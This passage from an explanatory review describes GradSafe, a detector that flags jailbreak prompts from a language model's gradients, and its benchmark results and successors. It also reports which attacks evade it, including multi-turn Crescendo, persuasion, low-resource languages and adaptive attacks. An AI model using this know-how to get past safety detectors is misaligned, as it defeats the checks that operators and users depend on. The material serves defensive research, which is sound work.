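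*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this approach with evidence from a related problem, protecting secrets that an application has given to a model. Across more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine setups, every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's own code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Filtering out unwanted payments or emails is harder than filtering out a known secret, because another user may want the same action.

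## GradSafe: detecting jailbreak prompts from a model's gradients

The self-reminder and BIPIA's defenses try to make a model respond well to a dangerous prompt. A detector instead examines the prompt first, so that an application can block it. Developers usually build detectors by training a model on thousands of labeled examples. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that needs only four, because it relies on what an existing model learned in safety training.

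### Gradients and the word "Sure"

A language model has billions of parameters, and a gradient contains one number for each of them. Each number is the rate at which the loss, −log p(reply | prompt), changes as that parameter increases. During training, a program uses the gradient to adjust every parameter slightly to make the desired reply more likely. GradSafe calculates the gradient but doesn't change the parameters.

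GradSafe pairs each prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient, which shows how the parameters would have to change to make the model more likely to give that reply. If the request is harmful, the change has to counteract safety training. Xie and colleagues conjectured that counteracting it requires similar changes to certain parameters whatever the harmful request is about, and that harmless requests produce a different pattern of changes.

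To compare two gradients, GradSafe uses cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The result is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a similarity of 1 because doubling both numbers doesn't change the direction, while (1, 2) and (2, −1) have a similarity of 0.

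### Finding the relevant parameters

The group used four reference prompts, two harmless and two unsafe. The harmless ones ask for a cake recipe and a story about pets. One unsafe prompt, taken from the self-reminder paper, asks for fake news about China, and the other is a jailbreak adapted from the Jailbreak Chat website.

The experiments used Llama-2-7B, which stores its parameters in matrices. The researchers split each matrix's gradient into its rows and columns, which gave 2,498,560 slices. For each slice, they averaged the gradients of the two unsafe prompts to make an unsafe reference, then measured how similar each of the four prompts' gradients was to it. They kept the slice if the unsafe prompts' average similarity exceeded the harmless prompts' average by more than 1.

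Xie and colleagues illustrate the calculation with three slices:

| Slice | Unsafe prompts | Harmless prompts | Gap between averages | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 | No |
| 2 | 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.45 − 0.45 = 0 | No |
| 3 | 0.9 and 0.8 | −0.3 and −0.2 | 0.85 − (−0.25) = 1.1 | Yes |

Similarity cannot exceed 1, so the gap can exceed 1 only if the harmless prompts' average is negative. In the slices the rule kept, harmless requests therefore tend to push the parameters away from the unsafe direction. The rule kept 11.78% of the rows and 3.53% of the columns, about 200,000 slices in total, which the group calls "safety-critical parameters".

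This selection slightly favors the unsafe prompts because their gradients are compared with their own average. Even two gradients of equal length at right angles would each have a similarity of 0.71 to their average. The pattern therefore needs to be tested on prompts that weren't used to choose the slices.

### Scoring a new prompt

The simpler version, GradSafe-Zero, pairs a new prompt with "Sure", calculates the gradient, and averages the gradient's similarity to the unsafe reference over all the kept slices. It flags the prompt if the average is above 0.25.

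GradSafe-Adapt uses logistic regression on labeled prompts to learn which slices matter most for a particular service. It multiplies each similarity by a weight, adds the results to get a total z, and converts z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training only these weights takes much less compute than fine-tuning a language model.

### Results on two benchmarks

Xie and colleagues tested GradSafe on two collections of prompts. ToxicChat contains real requests to a chatbot, labeled for toxicity. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe counterparts to test whether a detector mistakes harmless questions for dangerous ones. For example, one safe prompt asks how to whittle a knife, and its unsafe counterpart adds an intention to kill someone.

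Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the detector flags. A higher threshold usually improves precision but lowers recall. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. It is low if either one is low. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

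A detector that guesses at random has an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of unsafe prompts in the test. That share is 0.44 for XSTest and 0.07 for ToxicChat, where 366 of the 5,083 test prompts are unsafe according to *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026). GradSafe's AUPRC is therefore a larger improvement over guessing on ToxicChat, even though it is lower there than on XSTest.

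| Detector | ToxicChat AUPRC | ToxicChat F1 | XSTest AUPRC | XSTest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe-Zero | 0.755 | 0.707 | 0.936 | 0.900 |
| Llama Guard | 0.635 | 0.517 | 0.889 | 0.819 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.604 | 0.246 | 0.779 | 0.577 |
| GPT-4 | – | 0.604 | – | 0.921 |
| Llama-2 | – | 0.373 | – | 0.672 |

Llama Guard is a version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on about 10,000 prompts and responses to recognize unsafe content. GradSafe-Zero beat it on both benchmarks without any fine-tuning. But on ToxicChat, GradSafe-Zero missed a third of the unsafe prompts, and a quarter of the prompts it flagged were harmless.

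The researchers also asked GPT-4 and Llama-2 directly whether each prompt was safe. GPT-4 did slightly better than GradSafe on XSTest. Xie and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's greater ability, and they could not run GradSafe on GPT-4 because its parameters are secret. Llama-2 labeled almost every unsafe XSTest prompt unsafe, but its precision of 0.509 means it also flagged about three quarters of the safe ones. GradSafe, which uses Llama-2's gradients, was far better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones.

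GradSafe-Adapt raised AUPRC on ToxicChat to 0.816. With 20% of the training data, it performed about as well as Llama Guard fine-tuned on all of it.

### What the method depends on

Choosing the right slices matters. When the group compared whole gradients instead, GradSafe-Zero's AUPRC on ToxicChat fell from 0.755 to 0.633.

The choice of unsafe reference prompts also affects GradSafe's performance. The researchers drew random pairs from a pool of ten and repeated the XSTest experiment ten times. AUPRC averaged 0.911 with a standard deviation of 0.042, so some pairs could score below Llama Guard's 0.889. With five unsafe prompts, the average rose to 0.928 and the standard deviation halved. Changing the harmless prompts made almost no difference.

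Replacing "Sure" with "I'm sorry" lowered AUPRC on XSTest only from 0.936 to 0.914, but replacing it with the neutral word "I" lowered it to 0.687. The reply apparently has to be either an agreement or a refusal.

When GradSafe used the version of Llama-2 that had not undergone safety training, its AUPRC on XSTest fell to 0.574, not far above the 0.44 expected from guessing. This is good evidence that GradSafe detects something that safety training creates. It also means that GradSafe, like the self-reminder, depends on how well someone else has trained the underlying model.

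GradSafe is a white-box method and requires a gradient calculation for every prompt. An operator could in principle run it on an open model to screen prompts for a closed one, but the scores would reflect the open model's safety training. Xie and colleagues also suggested using it to remove harmful examples from customers' fine-tuning data. They tested it only on classifying prompts, almost entirely with Llama-2.

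In a footnote to the paper, the group says it uses "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably. But a plain request for bomb-making instructions is unsafe without being a jailbreak, because it uses no trick to get around the model's training. XSTest consists of short, direct questions, so it hardly tests whether a method can detect disguised attacks. ToxicChat includes jailbreaks but mixes them with other toxic requests. The 2024 results therefore show that GradSafe can recognize harmful requests, but they don't establish how well it detects jailbreaks.

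### Two successors

Padakandla, Babar and colleagues (2025) tested disguised prompts directly in *SafeQuant*. They also calculated gradients for the reply "Sure", but recorded only a map of where the largest values occurred in the model's last five layers. They compressed this map by grouping similar patterns, then trained a classifier on labeled examples to separate the maps of safe prompts from those of harmful ones.

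| Benchmark | GradSafe F1 | SafeQuant F1 |
|---|---|---|
| WordGame (harmful words replaced with safe ones) | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| WildJailbreak (persuasive prompts) | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| ToxicChat | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| XSTest | 0.90 | 0.85 |

GradSafe did badly on WordGame, flagging only 14% of the harmful prompts. But the comparison exaggerates SafeQuant's advantage, because SafeQuant's classifier had been trained on other WordGame prompts, while GradSafe had only its usual reference prompts. GradSafe-Adapt, which also learns from labeled data, would have been a fairer comparison. Its F1 on ToxicChat was 0.725 in the original paper, so SafeQuant is probably better on that dataset. Padakandla and colleagues also withheld one category of harm at a time from the WordGame training data, and SafeQuant still classified 86% to 97% of the prompts in the withheld category correctly. Those prompts covered new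 subjects but still used the WordGame disguise, so the test doesn't show whether SafeQuant can detect other disguises.

Gradient-Controlled Decoding, developed at Amazon, builds on the finding that a refusal also produces a useful gradient. It calculates one score with "Sure" and another with "Sorry", and flags a prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. It starts the answer to a flagged prompt with a refusal, but the model still writes the rest.

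According to the abstract, the method produces 52% fewer false alarms than GradSafe at similar recall, but this describes only one of the paper's three benchmarks. On XSTest, the reported percentages work out to 15 false alarms for the method and 32 for GradSafe, though the method missed 18 unsafe prompts and GradSafe missed 10. On ToxicChat, the method raised more false alarms than GradSafe (129 compared with 79) but missed fewer unsafe prompts (100 compared with 123). The third benchmark contains no harmless prompts, so false alarms can't occur on it. The second score therefore seems to reduce one kind of error while increasing the other, in opposite directions on XSTest and ToxicChat.

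Chiniya and colleagues measured an added delay of only 13 to 18 milliseconds before the first word. They ran the method on five small models, including some from the newer Qwen3 family, and its F1 score on XSTest ranged from 0.83 to 0.92. They acknowledge that calculating gradients takes extra memory and that they did not study conversations of several turns.

### Tests on jailbreaks and other models

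Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested GradSafe more directly against actual jailbreaks in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, a survey of systems that screen a model's inputs or outputs. They ran nine kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B, and on average 64% of the attempts got past GradSafe. The rate was 4% for AutoDAN, which searches automatically for readable jailbreaks, but 92% for harmful requests in Bengali and 99% for X-Teaming, in which AI agents plan an attack over several turns. Llama Guard did slightly worse than GradSafe on average when it checked only the prompts, letting through 70%.

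An attack that gets past a detector can still fail, because the model may refuse it. Llama-3 refused most of the attacks on its own, and adding GradSafe lowered the average attack success rate only from 23.7% to 22.4%. GradSafe mostly caught attacks that would have failed anyway. It also used more memory than several guardrails that run a separate language model. The survey ranked it tenth of 13 configurations on a combined measure of security, efficiency and false alarms.

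Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, compared GradSafe with their own detector on four models and ten types of attack. They used AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so guessing gives 0.5. GradSafe averaged 0.813 on Llama-2 and 0.632 on Llama-3, but only 0.473 on Mistral and 0.380 on Vicuna, where it tended to rate attacks as safer than harmless prompts. The self-reminder also did badly on Mistral and Vicuna, so weak safety training is a plausible explanation. Even on Llama-2, GradSafe scored 0.252 against attacks that use persuasion.

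GradSafe handled harmless prompts with alarming words better than SelfDefend, a detector that uses a language model to judge each prompt. At a setting that flagged 4% of ordinary harmless prompts, GradSafe flagged 9% of those with alarming words, while SelfDefend flagged 55%. But against Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attacks, GradSafe's detection rate fell to 12% on Llama-2 and zero on Vicuna.

### Conversations

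An attacker can also spread a harmful request over several messages. Minghong Fang, the second author of the GradSafe paper, helped test the detector on such attacks in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran GradSafe with Llama-3.1-8B on groups of consecutive user messages and scored each conversation by its highest-scoring group. For attacks, they used 537 conversations in which people had tried to jailbreak a model.

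With groups of three messages, AUROC was 0.98 when the harmless conversations were AI-written ones about subjects such as cooking and travel, but 0.76 when they were 2,000 real conversations. A threshold chosen on the AI-written conversations flagged 91% of the real ones, which would make the detector useless in practice. A few of these alarms may have been justified, because some of the real conversations contained jailbreak text that the researchers had deliberately left in and counted as harmless.

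Scoring each message separately worked better, with an AUROC of 0.81. Sheta and colleagues think additional harmless text dilutes the signal. But scoring messages separately still caught only 51% of the attacks when they allowed false alarms on 10% of the harmless conversations. On Qwen2.5-7B, no setting reached an AUROC above 0.59, although they had chosen new parameters for that model.

GradSafe did no better than chance at detecting Crescendo, an automated attack that begins with innocent questions and gradually leads the model towards harmful material. For the 149 attacks that succeeded, AUROC was 0.50 with single messages and 0.31 with groups of three. The attacker rarely states the harmful request, and the dangerous content usually appears first in the model's answers, which GradSafe never examines.
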